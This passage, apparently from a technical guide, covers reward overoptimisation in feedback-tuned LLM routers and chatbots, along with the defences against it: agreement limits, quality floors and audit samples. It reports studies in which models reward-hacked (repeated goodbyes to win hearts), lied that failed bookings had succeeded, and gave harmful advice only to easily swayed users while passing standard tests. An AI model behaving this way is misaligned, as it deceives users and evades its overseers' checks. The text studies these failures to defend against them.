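Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which the gold score first rises, and $\beta$ determines how soon the proxy's errors cancel the gain. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the curve looks like this:

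| Distance $d$ | Answers to choose from ($n$) | Gain in the gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$ and returns to its starting value at $d = 4$, while the proxy score keeps rising. Going half the distance to the peak gives three-quarters of the maximum gain. An operator who doesn't know where the peak is should aim short of her best guess, because on this curve stopping too soon still improves the service, while going too far can leave it worse than before she started.

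Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted results well up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which retrains the model instead of filtering its answers, they fitted $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Reinforcement learning had to move the model much further to produce the same gain or damage, so an operator can't assume that a distance that is safe with one method is safe with another.

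### What more feedback buys

Some newer methods train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, so the problem persists without a separate reward model. Longer answers are known to do better in such comparisons, but correcting for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

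Gao and colleagues found that more training data for the proxy gave better gold scores, but they had no clean formula for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They treat optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9, so each further improvement takes many more candidates. Feedback limits the search as well, because $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ candidates. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain in true quality is at most

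$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given request.

In their experiments, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only 40 percent over that range. A plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact curve is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues also conclude that $K$ should grow with $\log M$. If $K$ grows one for one with $\log M$, doubling the feedback justifies adding only about 0.7 to $K$. An operator who sets such limits by segment should set tighter ones for segments with little feedback.

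This rule assumes that the labels reflect true quality plus random noise. Aouad and colleagues' experiments included noise that reversed about a third of the labels, and the relationship still held. But users who overlook errors on hard requests bias the labels, and more such feedback would only reinforce the fast-and-slow router's wrong choice.

### How far a router can move

A router that chooses from a short list can't move far from its starting policy on this scale. If the starting policy gives an option probability $p$, the divergence from always choosing that option is $\log(1/p)$. A router that starts with five equally likely skills can therefore reach a divergence of at most $\log 5$, or 1.6, which makes $d$ about 1.3. Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ tests reached a divergence of about 10, or a $d$ of 3.2.

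But a change can be harmful even when the distance is short. Suppose the fast-and-slow router starts by sending 90 percent of hard requests to the slow model and 10 percent to the fast one, and training then moves them all to the fast model. The divergence is $\log 10$, or 2.3, on hard requests and zero on simple ones. A fifth of requests are hard, so the average divergence is 0.46 and $d$ is 0.68. A system at that distance in the table above would still be improving, but here the share of hard requests answered correctly has fallen from 82 to 55 percent.

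Quality also began to fall with the first request the router moved. When a router chooses between two options for one type of request, each request it moves from one to the other changes the expected number of correct answers by the same amount. Quality therefore rises steadily if the proxy ranks the two options correctly and falls steadily if it doesn't. Quality can rise and then fall only if there is a mix of request types or at least three options.

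*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a choice among three options, and the analysis would apply equally to a router choosing among three skills. The first skill achieves nothing. The second is always quick but right only 10 percent of the time, and the third is right 91 percent of the time but quick only 10 percent of the time. If the reward gives one point for a right answer and one for a quick one, the second skill averages 1.10 points and the third 1.01.

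Li and colleagues start with a policy that uses the useless skill 50 percent of the time, the accurate one 45 percent and the quick one 5 percent. Training first moves requests away from the useless skill, mostly to the accurate one because it is already common, and then gradually moves everything to the quick one. If the goal is 90 percent correctness and 10 percent speed, the policy's value starts at 0.38, rises for a while and ends near 0.19. Always choosing the accurate skill would give 0.83. An operator who checked quality only early in training would see the router improving on every measure.

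### Meta's Love reactions

Han and colleagues showed what happened with live users when Meta put more weight on a feedback signal. They wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. Users put a heart on only about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages, but Meta had enough traffic for this to provide plenty of examples.

They also checked which signals predicted that a new user would still be active 8 to 14 days after trying the chatbot. Users whose first-day rate of hearts was 10 points higher had 8 percent higher odds of staying. For thumbs up, the same difference went with 5 percent higher odds. This is a correlation across users, though. Someone who already likes the chatbot will probably give hearts and come back, so the result doesn't show that getting more hearts from the same person would make them more likely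 to stay.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the model, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on predicted helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They tested each version on about a million live prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
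| Unsafe answers on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The estimate of the smaller rise in hearts is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 percent. Han and colleagues put the losses in helpfulness at 4 and 16 percent, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the score comes from a reward model and its zero point is arbitrary. Differences between scores are easier to interpret because the reward model learned from annotators' choices between pairs of answers. If its scores are well calibrated, a drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 percent of the time, which is a real loss but a smaller one than "16 percent" suggests.

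Before this experiment, Han and colleagues had compared the reward model's predictions with live results for ten versions of the chatbot. The correlation was 0.95, and they concluded that the predictions could help decide which models to release. But Meta had not directly optimised any of those ten versions for hearts, so the test could not show whether the predictions would stay accurate for versions that were. For the two optimised versions, the average predicted rate of hearts rose by 18 and 33 percent, while the actual rate rose by 9.7 and 28 percent. Both gaps are within the margin of error, so the reward model may still have predicted hearts fairly well. However, Meta could not have foreseen the loss of helpfulness from even a perfect prediction of hearts.

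Han and colleagues saw reward hacking only in the version with a weight of 0.3, which in some conversations said goodbye at every turn, even to a user typing gibberish. But the version with a weight of 0.1, which they describe as free of visible hacking, said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The lower weight produced about a third as many extra hearts as the higher weight, but more than 60 percent as many extra goodbyes. Someone reading a few transcripts could easily miss a phrase that appears in one message out of 50, but counting common phrases in each version would reveal the change.

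The goodbyes probably account for little of the increase in hearts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. If that was still true in the live test, the extra goodbyes raised the total by only about 2 percent. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone. The largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where warmth may be part of what people want, so it's harder to say whether the change in tone was gaming. But the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so the increase in hearts is no evidence that the chatbot became more accurate.

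### Users who can be swayed

Averages over a million prompts can also hide serious harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this in a simulation. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on approval and disapproval from simulated users, whose reactions came from other language models. There were four settings:

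- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved when the chatbot encouraged them.
- When users asked for help with a booking, the booking tool failed, but they couldn't see the error.
- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked for advice and gave better ratings later if they went ahead.
- Users asked political questions and approved of answers that agreed with them.

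The model had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases. Within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, playing down the risks of harmful choices and endorsing extreme political views.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of users easy to sway, while the rest disapproved of harmful encouragement. The trained model learned to identify the 2 percent from their background descriptions and gave them harmful advice, while responding appropriately to everyone else. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference between the trained model and the original. The test questions did not resemble the conversations in which the model had learned to give harmful advice.

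The remedies gave mixed results. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75 percent of the training data in some runs. This did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in several cases. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter was less likely to catch this.

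These results show what training can do if some users react this way, but not how many real users do. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic, and they tested the 2 percent case only in the therapy setting. Meta's experiment and OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update have since shown with real users that optimising for approval can change a chatbot's manner. But Han and colleagues' results are divided by type of conversation, so they don't show whether easily influenced users fared worse than others.

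A router tuned on approval can learn which users like the most agreeable model. Suppose 98 percent of users approve of 80 percent of a careful model's answers and 60 percent of an agreeable model's. The other 2 percent approve of 60 percent of the careful model's answers and 90 percent of the agreeable model's. A router without data on individual users will send everyone to the careful model, while one with access to each user's history will send the 2 percent to the agreeable model. Overall approval rises by 0.6 points, which few operators would investigate, and any harm falls on that 2 percent. Withholding users' histories from the router would prevent this, but also useful personalisation.

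### Small weights and several reward models

Meta limited the damage by choosing a small weight. Li and colleagues tested how reliable that approach is. They trained models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and a second that was much easier to earn. In one test, the second reward went to any response shorter than 200 tokens. In the other, it went to any negative final answer, although the correct answer was negative for only about 5 percent of the problems. The table gives the share of problems that each trained model solved in at least one of four attempts.

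| How the rewards were combined | Short answers, smaller model | Short answers, larger model | Negative answers, smaller model | Negative answers, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Equal weights | 13.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.9 for correctness, 0.1 for the other | 20.2% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 61.6% |
| Constraint with an adjustable penalty | 14.0% | 22.2% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
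| Second reward only if the answer is correct | 45.3% | 58.1% | 49.4% | 63.2% |

A weight of 0.1 worked in only one of the four cases. Li and colleagues tried several weights on the smaller model, and the lower ones only delayed the collapse.

Much of this failure comes from the training method, which many routers don't use. The model attempts each problem several times, and the method scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose none of eight attempts is correct and only one is short. If brevity has a weight of 0.1, the short attempt earns 0.1 and the others earn 0. After the division, the short attempt scores 2.65, and it would score the same with a weight of 0.001. The weight therefore has almost no effect on problems the model seldom solves.

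A contextual bandit that estimates the average reward of each option doesn't divide in this way, so a small weight stays small. But its choices change abruptly as the weight changes. In the fast-and-slow example, the best policy sends every hard request to the slow model if the penalty for waiting is 5.9 points, and none if it is 6.1. Meta could see hearts and goodbyes rise together as it raised the weight, whereas a router's operator might see no change until a whole segment moves. Before choosing a weight, the operator can use the logs to compute the best routing for a range of weights, and avoid any weight close to a value at which a segment switches.

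Another option is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which this reduced reward hacking, but Li and colleagues point out that it doesn't eliminate the problem, because such models share systematic errors. Both observations should apply to routers. Suppose three reward models, each trained on a different sample of the logs, score a rarely used skill at 99, 92 and 70 and a well-tested one at 84, 83 and 85. The rarely used skill has the higher average, 87 against 84, but its lowest score is 70 against 83, so a cautious router that compares lowest scores would stay with the well-tested skill. On hard requests in the fast-and-slow example, however, all three reward models would have learned from users who missed the same errors, so all three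 would score the fast model higher.

### Stopping early and penalising distance

To stop near the peak, an operator has to know when performance on the goal starts to fall, and she can't learn this from the reward. Williams and colleagues selected the version of each model with the highest reward, as they expect a developer would, and those versions were harmful. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak only because they had a gold score.

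Miao and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no gold score. Using their reward model's internal representation of each answer, they flag answers from the trained model that would be very unusual for the starting model. They report that gamed answers stood out in this way across four language models and 15 datasets, so a growing share of flagged answers is a reason to stop. This method doesn't transfer directly to a router, because the models it selects from keep producing the same kinds of answers. An operator could instead flag combinations of request and model that used to be rare, such as hard requests going to the fast model, and have someone grade those first.

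A penalty on distance is meant to limit optimisation automatically by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. For a given distance, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Meta's training also included such a penalty, but the goodbyes still increased.

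For a router, the best policy under such a penalty has a simple form:

$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto \pi_0(a \mid x)\, e^{b\, \hat{r}(x, a)},$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the predicted reward and a larger $b$ means a weaker penalty. On hard requests, the fast model has a predicted reward of 0.91 and the slow model 0.87. If the router starts by sending 10 percent of them to the fast model, a $b$ of 10 raises this share to 14 percent and a $b$ of 100 raises it to 86 percent. The share of hard requests answered correctly falls from 82 percent to 81 or 59. The penalty reduces the harm from a bad proxy, but it would hold back an equally large improvement just as much. It also has to refer to the original policy. If the operator uses last week's policy as $\pi_0$ each time, ten weekly updates with a $b$ of 10 end at the same 86 percent.

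### Constraints on an independent quality score

A hard constraint lets the router raise its reward only while a separate measure of quality stays above a floor. Han and colleagues suggest a similar fix for the goodbyes, optimising hearts only where predicted helpfulness is high, but they didn't try it.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the constrained version did no better than equal weights. It used a common technique that turns the constraint into a penalty and keeps adjusting the penalty's weight, so the model could collapse during training. An operator with few options and segments doesn't need that technique, because she can calculate each candidate policy's expected quality from graded answers and reject any policy that falls below the floor before it reaches users.

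Suppose that, in the fast-and-slow example, she requires 92 percent of all answers to be correct. Correctness starts at 93 percent and would fall by 6 points if every hard request moved, so the router can move one-sixth of them. It will move that many, because each move raises satisfaction a little, and weekly errors will rise from 7,000 to 8,000. The floor therefore has to be a level she would accept, since the router will probably end up there.

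The operator also needs a correctness floor for each important segment. If a new version of the fast model answers 97 percent of simple requests correctly instead of 95, overall correctness rises by 1.6 points. With only an overall floor of 93 percent, the router could move more than a quarter of the hard requests to the fast model, and her report would still show 93 percent. A floor of 85 percent on hard requests would prevent this.

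Li and colleagues' remedy is to give the second reward only when the answer is correct. It kept most of the accuracy in all four of their tests, and the larger model's responses were 44 percent shorter than when it was rewarded for correctness alone. A router could use the same rule for speed, but the size of the bonus would matter more. If a correct quick answer earns 1 point and a correct slow answer 0.5, the same ratio Li and colleagues used, then on hard requests the fast model, which is right 55 percent of the time, averages 0.55 points, and the slow model, which is right 85 percent of the time, averages 0.425. The router therefore picks the worse model even though the reward counts every error. Li and colleagues' proof that the rule works doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that both options are equally likely to earn the two rewards together, and a slow model never earns the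 one for speed. In this example, the router chooses the slow model only if a correct slow answer is worth at least 0.65 points.

The rule also requires a correctness label for every request used in training, which most operators have only for tasks with a checkable result, such as code with tests. A floor needs only enough graded answers to estimate each model's accuracy in each segment. This makes a floor more practical than the rule for a router with few options, provided the graders can find the errors that users miss.

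## Limiting how far each update can change the routing

A quality floor depends on graders, and a router that retrains every week can change thousands of decisions before anyone has graded the results. An operator can therefore also limit how much a single update changes the routing, regardless of how much the update is predicted to raise the score. Kachuee and colleagues describe in detail such a limit in Amazon's Alexa router. The limit protects well against sudden damage but much less against gradual damage, because small permitted changes can add up to a large one.

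### How Alexa mixes two models

Kachuee and colleagues saw two dangers in training only for reward. A new policy could raise the average reward while handling rarely used services worse, or it could try so many alternatives that customers suffered until the next retraining. Their router therefore contains two models, one that learns to copy the choices in the log regardless of reward, and one that uses inverse-propensity weights to learn to maximise reward, an estimate of satisfaction. For each request, the router makes a weighted random choice of which model selects the skill.

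Each intent, such as playing music or buying something, has its own weight. To set it, engineers measure how far the reward-maximising model $\pi$ agrees with the current policy $\pi_0$ on intent $j$:

$$\kappa_j = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid x) - \pi_0(a \mid x)\right|\right].$$

If the current policy plays the film *Frozen* with probability 0.9 and the new model with probability 0.7, the soundtrack's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The two differences add up to 0.4, so agreement on that request is 80 percent. Given a floor $\tilde{\kappa}$, the copying model handles a share $m_j$ of the requests:

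$$m_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \kappa_j \ge \tilde{\kappa} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\tilde{\kappa} - \kappa_j}{1 - \kappa_j} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With agreement of 80 percent and a floor of 90 percent, the formula gives (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), so the copying model handles half the requests. Its decisions all match the current policy, and 80 percent of the decisions on the other half do, so average agreement is 90 percent. The formula assumes perfect copying. If the copying model reproduced only 98 percent of decisions, the average would be 89 percent.

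Before each release, engineers use logs to estimate the new policy's reward and agreement for each segment. Experts have set *guard-rails*, which are limits on such metrics. If an update crosses one, it is blocked and a person investigates. Otherwise, the system deploys it automatically.

### Four weekly updates

In the live experiment on about six million customers, Kachuee and colleagues set the floor at 90 percent for every intent. Their estimates from the logs were as follows.

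| Policy | Estimated reward | Agreement with the original router |
|---|---|---|
| First | 93.37% | 98.06% |
| Second | 93.41% | 98.01% |
| Third | 93.88% | 97.75% |
| Fourth | 93.75% | 97.71% |

The estimates correctly predicted that the fourth policy would get a lower reward than the third, but the system deployed it because the predicted loss was within the guard-rails' tolerance. The experiment covered about 40 million requests a week, so if the reward simply counted satisfied requests, a loss of 0.13 points would mean 52,000 fewer satisfied requests each week. An operator might accept that loss once, but a guard-rail that compares each policy only with its predecessor could allow another loss of the same size every week.

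The estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the live results, although the values themselves differed. This supports using logs to rank policies before release, but four policies is a very small sample. If each policy contributed one point to the comparison, unrelated numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.89 about one time in 18.

The offline and live figures both measure the same reward, which an earlier 49-day trial also tracked. The agreement rate is independent of the reward, but it measures how many decisions changed, not whether they improved. The only direct evidence about routing quality is a list of seven requests, five that the new router handled better and two that it handled worse. It correctly sent "get some cheeto puffs" to shopping instead of question answering, but it answered "what is the best song in the world" with a music search. Kachuee and colleagues chose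 these examples as illustrations, so nobody can estimate an error rate from them.

The correlation therefore shows that logs can predict the reward, but it doesn't show how well the reward tracks the goal of giving customers the right skill. The reward probably tracks that goal better than the satisfaction score did in the fast-and-slow example, since Alexa's users quickly notice a wrong song. But the experiment establishes only that Amazon could retrain weekly without disrupting routing and raise measured satisfaction. Finding out whether customers got the right skill more often would have required grading a random sample of requests.

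### Small changes that add up

The experiment also couldn't show how far the routing would move under repeated updates. Because test slots were limited, Kachuee and colleagues left the copying model unchanged, so it kept pulling every new policy back towards the original router. In normal operation, engineers retrain the copying model too, though less often than the reward-maximising model, and it gradually learns to copy the reward-maximising model's choices.

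When each update has to agree only with the policy before it, the permitted changes can add up. After $n$ updates, a floor of $\tilde{\kappa}$ guarantees agreement with the first policy of only

$$\max\{0,\; 1 - n(1 - \tilde{\kappa})\}.$$

| Floor for each update | After 4 updates | After 10 updates | After 52 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 98% | 92% | 80% | 0% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 48% |

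These worst cases assume that every update changes different requests. If each of four updates instead changed a random tenth of the requests, and none ever changed back, about 66 percent would keep their original routing. The worst case is still quite realistic, because changes in a tuned router aren't random and the same reward pushes every update in the same direction.

Suppose the fast-and-slow operator sets a 90 percent floor on hard requests, and the reward-maximising model would send all of them to the fast model. Each update then moves 2,000 of the 20,000 hard requests and adds 600 errors a week. After ten updates, all the hard requests go to the fast model, although no update has crossed the limit. A 90 percent floor on all traffic combined would be even weaker, because it would allow 10,000 requests to move at once, and two updates would be enough.

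The operator can prevent this by comparing every new policy with a fixed reference, the original policy, perhaps using the same frozen router that serves her control group. No more than 2,000 hard requests can then ever move, but this limit also applies to requests that would move to a much better model.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this choice for diagnostic software that companies keep updating. They worried about "bio-creep", a term from drug trials for the slow decline that occurs when each new treatment only has to be nearly as good as the last. In their simulations, approval software accepted a new version if its sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) were each no more than 5 points below the reference version's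 and at least one was higher. The proposed versions slowly got worse in one simulation, and in another they improved at first, then alternately declined and improved.

| Reference for each new version | Final sensitivity, steady decline (0.788 at the start) | Final sensitivity, rise and fall (0.697 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
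| Every version approved so far | 0.778 | 0.799 |

The fixed reference did well when versions declined steadily. It did badly in the second simulation, because once the software had improved, a version much worse than the current one could still beat the original. Comparing each version with all its approved predecessors worked in both cases.

Feng and colleagues compared versions on accuracy, whereas Alexa's floor is based only on how many decisions change. A router's operator could combine them by limiting how far each new policy can move from both the last policy and a fixed reference, and replacing the reference only when the current policy does better on graded requests. This works best when traffic is stable. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of versions shift over time, comparing with all predecessors gave an average sensitivity of 0.687, lower than the 0.712 from never updating.

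### A separate budget for each kind of request

A wrong purchase is worse than a wrong song because it costs money. Kachuee and Lee (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, therefore let experts set a range for how often the new policy must agree with the current one in each domain. In one configuration, the required agreement was at least 99 percent for shopping, home automation and notifications, 90 to 97 percent for music, and 80 to 95 percent for general knowledge.

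The upper limits are unusual because they force the router to depart from its current policy. For music, at least 3 percent of the routing must differ, so that the log keeps gaining information about alternatives. Some customers will get worse results from these experiments, so the experts reserved them for domains where a mistake does little harm.

Kachuee and Lee also apply the range to each request instead of to the average over an intent. Under Alexa's original rule, a 99 percent floor would let the router send 1 percent of an intent's requests somewhere completely different every time. Under the newer rule, a request that always went to one skill should still go there at least 99 percent of the time. Training penalizes violations, which makes them rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The best version removed between 61 and 78 percent of them, averaged across domains. In offline estimates,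 the limits reduced the reward from 89.45 percent to between 88.4 and 88.9 percent.

In live tests with a target of 99 percent, the mixing method reached 98.13 percent agreement, so it changed almost twice as many decisions as intended. Imperfect copying could explain this. If the copying model reproduced only 98.5 percent of decisions, no weighting of the coin could bring agreement to 99 percent. The constrained router reached 99.11 percent, and its reward rose by 0.19 percent relative to its control group, while the mixing method produced no measurable gain. Kachuee and Lee argue that the reward-maximising model in the older design learns without regard to the budget. The coin then discards its good changes as often as its bad ones. The two tests ran at different times, and reward was again the only measure of success.

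### Repairing faults that people report

Requiring a minimum level of agreement with the existing policy also makes its mistakes harder to correct. *Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems* (Ahuja, Kachuee et al., 2023) notes that the reward is unreliable for faults in narrow slices of traffic, even when those faults matter greatly to the business. When a customer reports one, engineers usually write a rule that overrides the learned policy. Such rules reduce the traffic the router handles. They may also depend on the policy's output, so they can fail after the policy is retrained, and the old mistake can return.

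Ahuja and colleagues collected about 50 examples from 10 to 15 reported defects. Some record a choice the router must not repeat, and others record the right choice. The system runs each new policy on these examples before release. For each example, it estimates the probability $f$ that the policy chooses wrongly and the probability $q$ that the policy, rather than an override, will handle the request. The probability that both happen is at least $f + q - 1$, and the system blocks the update if this minimum exceeds a threshold. For example, if $f$ is 99 percent and $q$ is 5 percent, the minimum is 4 percent.

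This check is deliberately lenient so that it doesn't block updates without good reason. If $f$ and $q$ are both 60 percent, the real probability of a wrong choice reaching a customer could be anything from 20 to 60 percent, and the system uses 20 percent.

Two-thirds of the examples also served as training data, with the lowest possible reward for forbidden choices and the highest for correct ones. The new policy fixed 70 percent of the failures among the training examples and handled all the held-out examples correctly. A live test found no significant effect on the average reward. The held-out set had only about 16 examples, which came from the same defects as the training examples, so the result is only weak evidence of how the policy would handle new kinds of fault.

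Still, this is a better check on quality than Alexa's guard-rails on estimated reward, because people specified which choices were right. It covers only faults that somebody noticed and reported, so it would miss most of the fast model's errors on hard requests. Examples also go out of date as skills change, and Ahuja and colleagues found it hard to decide when to retire them.

### Promising a minimum quality

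Several recent routers set a floor on quality instead of agreement. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* requires that, over $T$ requests, a share of at least $1 - \epsilon$ satisfy the user with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$\Pr[\,S \ge (1-\epsilon)\,T\,] \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $S$ is the number of satisfactory responses. This is stricter than a requirement on the average. A router with exactly an 80 percent chance of satisfying each user would fall short of an 80 percent target in about half of all runs. To meet it with 95 percent probability over 1,000 requests, the router needs an average chance of about 82 percent.

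The router keeps a running debt $\lambda_t$, which grows after an unsatisfactory response and shrinks after a satisfactory one. With an 80 percent target, it takes roughly four successes to pay off one failure. For each request, the router picks the option with the lowest value of

$$c(a) - \lambda_t\, \hat{u}_t(a),$$

where $c(a)$ is the cost and $\hat{u}_t(a)$ is an optimistic estimate of the chance that option $a$ will satisfy the user. With no debt, it picks the cheapest model. As the debt grows, it gives more weight to satisfaction. It also aims slightly above the target, to allow for bad luck. In tests with simulated satisfaction, the full method met the requirement in almost every run, while versions without the debt or the safety margin almost never did.

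The proof assumes that every user gives feedback and that the feedback correctly records whether the response met the user's requirements. It also assumes that satisfaction follows a logistic formula with fixed weights, and that one fallback model has a known satisfaction rate above the target. Few chat assistants get feedback from every user. The test with real language models used no user feedback and instead calculated satisfaction by applying a formula to another model's ratings.

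*MESS+* (2025) describes an earlier router that also learns satisfaction rates from users and guarantees a minimum service level. In *PROTEUS*, Bhatti, Vaddina and Birru (2026) instead let the operator set an accuracy target, and report that their router met or exceeded it on two benchmarks. Accuracy is closer to the goal in the fast-and-slow example, but the operator has to pay graders to measure it on live traffic.

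An accuracy floor can fail even when the grades are correct, if the operator picks the cheapest router that passes. Suppose she requires 85 percent accuracy on hard requests and tests ten cheap routers whose true accuracy is 83.5 percent, each on a separate sample of 400 graded answers. Each router has about a 21 percent chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 90 percent.

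*When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using recorded answers from a routing benchmark. The routers could decline requests, so each had to answer a minimum share of them as well as stay below an error limit. The cheapest router that passed a check on one sample broke at least one of these limits on fresh data in 32 percent of deployments. Choosing the router first and then checking it on separate data still gave a failure rate of 21 percent. Requiring a 10-point margin on both limits reduced the rate to 1.8 percent, and a 5-point margin combined with an allowance for each router's statistical uncertainty reduced it to 0.7 percent. With either margin method, a router still qualified for deployment about 86 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent when choosing the cheapest one that passed.

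The limits that promise more about quality also assume more about the feedback:

| Limit | What it controls | What it assumes about the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Floor or range of agreement | How much the routing changes in one update | Nothing, since logged choices are enough |
| Check on reported defects | Whether known faults return | Somebody reported the fault, and the recorded answer is still right |
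| Comparison with approved versions | Loss of accuracy | Correct labels for representative cases, and a stable ranking of versions |
| Chance constraint on satisfaction | The share of satisfied users over a run | Every user responds and judges correctly, and preferences don't change |
| Floor with a statistical margin | Errors and unanswered requests on new traffic | Correct grades for a random sample, and traffic that stays the same |

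### What slower changes cost

A limit on change slows repairs as well as mistakes. Suppose a skill stops working, and all 10,000 weekly requests for one intent should go to another skill. With a 90 percent floor, the router can move only 1,000 more each week, so 45,000 requests will fail between the first update and the tenth. If the change had been a mistake that the operator discovered after a week, the floor would have reduced the number of affected requests from 10,000 to 1,000.

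Feng and colleagues' simulations show the same drawback when most updates are good. When a developer retrained a model on steadily growing data, approving every version gave an average sensitivity of 0.922, while comparing each version with all its approved predecessors gave 0.825. Both approaches ended at about 0.95, so the comparisons would have made patients wait longer for nearly the same software. Safety margins can also raise running costs. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the routers that passed the strictest of the rules described above cost on average more than twice as much per request as the cheapest ones that passed, although the two averages cover somewhat different sets of tasks.

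An operator therefore needs a way to bypass the limit, such as Amazon's hand-written rules, when she has confirmed a fault. She can set the tightest limits for segments where errors are serious or hard to notice, and allow faster changes where users quickly spot a bad result.

She also has to use the time that a slow update gives her. After the first update in the fast-and-slow example, the router has moved 2,000 hard requests. If graders compare both models' answers to 100 of them, they should find the fast model about 30 points less accurate, with a standard error of 6, which is clear enough to stop the second update. If nobody grades the answers, the floor only spreads the loss over ten weeks, which makes it harder to notice.

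## Measures kept outside the tuning loop

In the fast-and-slow example, grading 100 hard requests would have been enough to stop the second update. Such grades are a *held-out measure*, a measure of the goal that nobody uses to train or tune the system. An operator can also route a few requests at random, keep some users on an old router, wait for delayed outcomes, or survey users. These measures catch different failures and differ greatly in the resources they require. They lose some of their value each time the operator uses them to choose between updates.

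### How many answers to grade

An *audit sample* is a set of randomly drawn requests. People grade how well the system's handling of each request served the goal. The software should draw the requests before any feedback arrives, because a sample of complaints would leave out the errors nobody noticed. Graders see the request and the answer, but not which model wrote it or how the user reacted. Auditing mainly takes up graders' time, so the operator needs to know how many answers they must grade.

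Suppose graders check $n$ answers from each of two groups, such as users of an old router and a new one, and the true shares of correct answers are $p_1$ and $p_2$. The difference between the measured shares has a standard error of

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} .$$

At the conventional 5 percent significance level, the operator concludes that the groups differ when the measured difference exceeds $1.96s$ in either direction. This happens only 5 percent of the time if they are really equal. If the true difference is $d$, the measured one exceeds $d - 0.84s$ in 80 percent of samples. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (80 percent *power*), she therefore needs $d - 0.84s = 1.96s$, or $s = d/2.8$. Solving for $n$ gives

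$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} .$$

| What the graders compare | Shares correct | Graded answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, after every hard request has moved to the fast model | 93% and 87% | about 390 |
| All requests, after one update has moved a tenth of the hard ones | 93% and 92.4% | about 29,500 |
| Hard requests only, after the same update | 85% and 82% | about 2,400 |
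| The slow and fast models' answers to hard requests | 85% and 55% | about 33 |

Detecting a fall one-tenth as large takes about 76 times as many grades. If each answer takes ten minutes to grade, the last row requires 11 hours of work and the second row almost 10,000 hours.

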